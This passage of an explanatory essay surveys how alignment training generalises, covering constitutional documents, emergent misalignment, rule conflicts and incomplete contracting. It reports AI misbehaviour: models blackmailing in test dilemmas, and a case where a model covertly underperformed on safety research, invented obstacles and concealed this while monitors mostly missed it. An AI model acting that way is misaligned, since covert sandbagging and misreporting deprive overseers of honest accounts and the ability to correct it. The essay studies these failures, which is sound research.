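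The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of these texts demonstrated how to handle the tests, but training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model behaves as its pretraining text suggests an AI would, and in a dramatic story that often means doing something sinister. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

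This explanation resembles the one for emergent misalignment, since in both cases the training changes what kind of character the model plays. It may also explain why the effects of training on bad examples spread so easily. An aligned model would rarely hide security flaws in a customer's code, so learning to do so requires a large change. But Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test dilemmas, so it learns little from another transcript in which the assistant ignores a chance to do harm. Unless the transcript includes the assistant's reasons, it also doesn't show whether the assistant saw the opportunity and rejected it or didn't notice it.

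### Conflicting evidence on generalisation

OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on texts about aligned or misaligned AIs between pretraining and the later stages. Texts about misaligned AIs made the model score worse on tests that resembled those texts, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The kind of text made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

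At Anthropic, by contrast, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But given both results, it isn't safe to assume that training on good written principles will work for every model.

There is also evidence that training aimed at particular failures can generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Unlike in Anthropic's first attempt, the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks for each problem at once, which makes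 it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one test.

Even so, Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved. In December, seven months after the company published *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey says the interpretability team is moving towards work with more immediate uses in safety partly because of the need to anticipate how training will shape future models.

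### Specific rules and general principles

If reasons generalise better than examples, developers might do best to give a model a few broad principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, a model compares answers using written principles, and its judgements replace human preferences as the source of the reward. They compared a list of principles aimed at particular faults, such as a desire for power, with a single principle that amounted to doing what is best for humanity.

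The largest models generalised well from the single principle, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle never mentioned power. However, more detailed lists gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. Those models were far weaker than today's, but companies still combine general and specific guidance.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mainly on explanation and judgement, but it also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, which makes them suitable where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Elsewhere, it prefers judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation.

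Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule might generalise badly. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help. The model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself instead of caring about people. This would be emergent misalignment caused by a well-meant rule instead of insecure code. The concern is reasonable given the experiments with bad advice, although a mildly unhelpful rule is much weaker evidence of bad character than thousands of harmful answers.

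OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is organised more like a legal code. It ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Below these are default behaviours that users can change. The document still depends on judgement, since models are meant to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, and it uses worked examples to show what the rules mean.

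Both approaches have trouble when two principles conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios in which a model can't fully satisfy two legitimate values at once. A user might ask for a pricing plan that earns a company more money by charging poorer districts extra, where helping the user conflicts with fairness. The researchers gave such scenarios to 12 leading models and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' answers differed significantly. Strong disagreement was often a sign that the written guidance contradicted itself or allowed several readings.

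Adding rules to settle such cases creates more opportunities for conflict. With n rules, the number of pairs that could conflict is

n(n − 1)/2

Twenty rules make 190 pairs to check for conflicts, and 200 rules make 19,900. Most pairs will never conflict, but somebody has to find the ones that do. A general principle such as "weigh the harm against the benefit" avoids this work by leaving each conflict to the model, which makes its decisions harder to predict.

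A model also has to follow all the applicable rules at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) tested this by asking 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. Including a word is about as simple as an instruction can be, but when given 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Models also tended to follow instructions better when they came earlier in the list. The models date from mid-2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

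Small error rates add up quickly when a model has to follow many instructions. If it follows each of 500 instructions 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them in fewer than 1% of its answers. At 99.9%, that rises to about 61%. A long rulebook is easier to follow than this suggests, because most of its rules don't apply to any given request. The difficulty depends on how many rules apply at once, and tasks with many steps tend to involve more of them.

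### Why some gaps have to remain

People face a similar problem when they write contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it states what each side must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, writing more terms takes time and money, and courts can't verify some things that matter. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons.

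"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker can fill that gap using law, custom and a sense of what the employer would want.

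Better drafting can fill some gaps, and economists have studied how to handle the rest. If an employer pays generously for the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers may neglect the other parts, so a weaker incentive can produce better results overall. The health minister's system similarly neglected clinics when it moved all their money to bed nets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need something like the human ability to use shared norms to fill gaps.

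A loose instruction such as "carry the boxes carefully" relies on that ability. Language models have learned a lot about such norms from text, so they are much better placed to follow it than the robots Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind.

However, a system can understand a norm without acting on it. Human contracts also rely on enforcement: a worker who breaks a vase may have to pay for it. A worker who fills a gap in the contract in an unexpected way can usually explain why, and the employer can object. Leaving gaps to an AI system's judgement is much riskier if nobody can see how it filled them.

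### When a model's judgement goes unseen

OpenAI reported a case of this in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as research into making models more capable, but about 10% when they were described as safety research, and it didn't say that it was doing worse work.

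The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, might reasonably raise such doubts, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it would be premature to blame training in ethical judgement.

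An employee with the same doubts could decline the work or object, and the employer could then explain the purpose, change the task or give it to someone else. Astra's silence removed those choices. To address this, developers could let the model use some judgement about which work to accept but firmly require it to be honest about the work it does. The Model Spec already included such a rule in 2025, requiring models to carry out an instruction fully or be open about where they fall short. Writing down a clear, sensible rule therefore doesn't ensure that a model will follow it after training.

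This kind of failure is also hard to detect. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and Astra failed most of the graded items under either description, so developers can learn very little from a single failure. If the company had graded only 100 items of each kind, a difference between 10 and 16 successes could easily have been due to chance. Finding the pattern required a matched comparison, and to think of running one, a developer would first have to suspect that a task's stated purpose might matter.

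A model trained only to obey might not have had this gap. But it would also work just as hard for someone who wanted to teach another model to evade monitors for harmful reasons, unless its developers had foreseen the request and written a rule against it.
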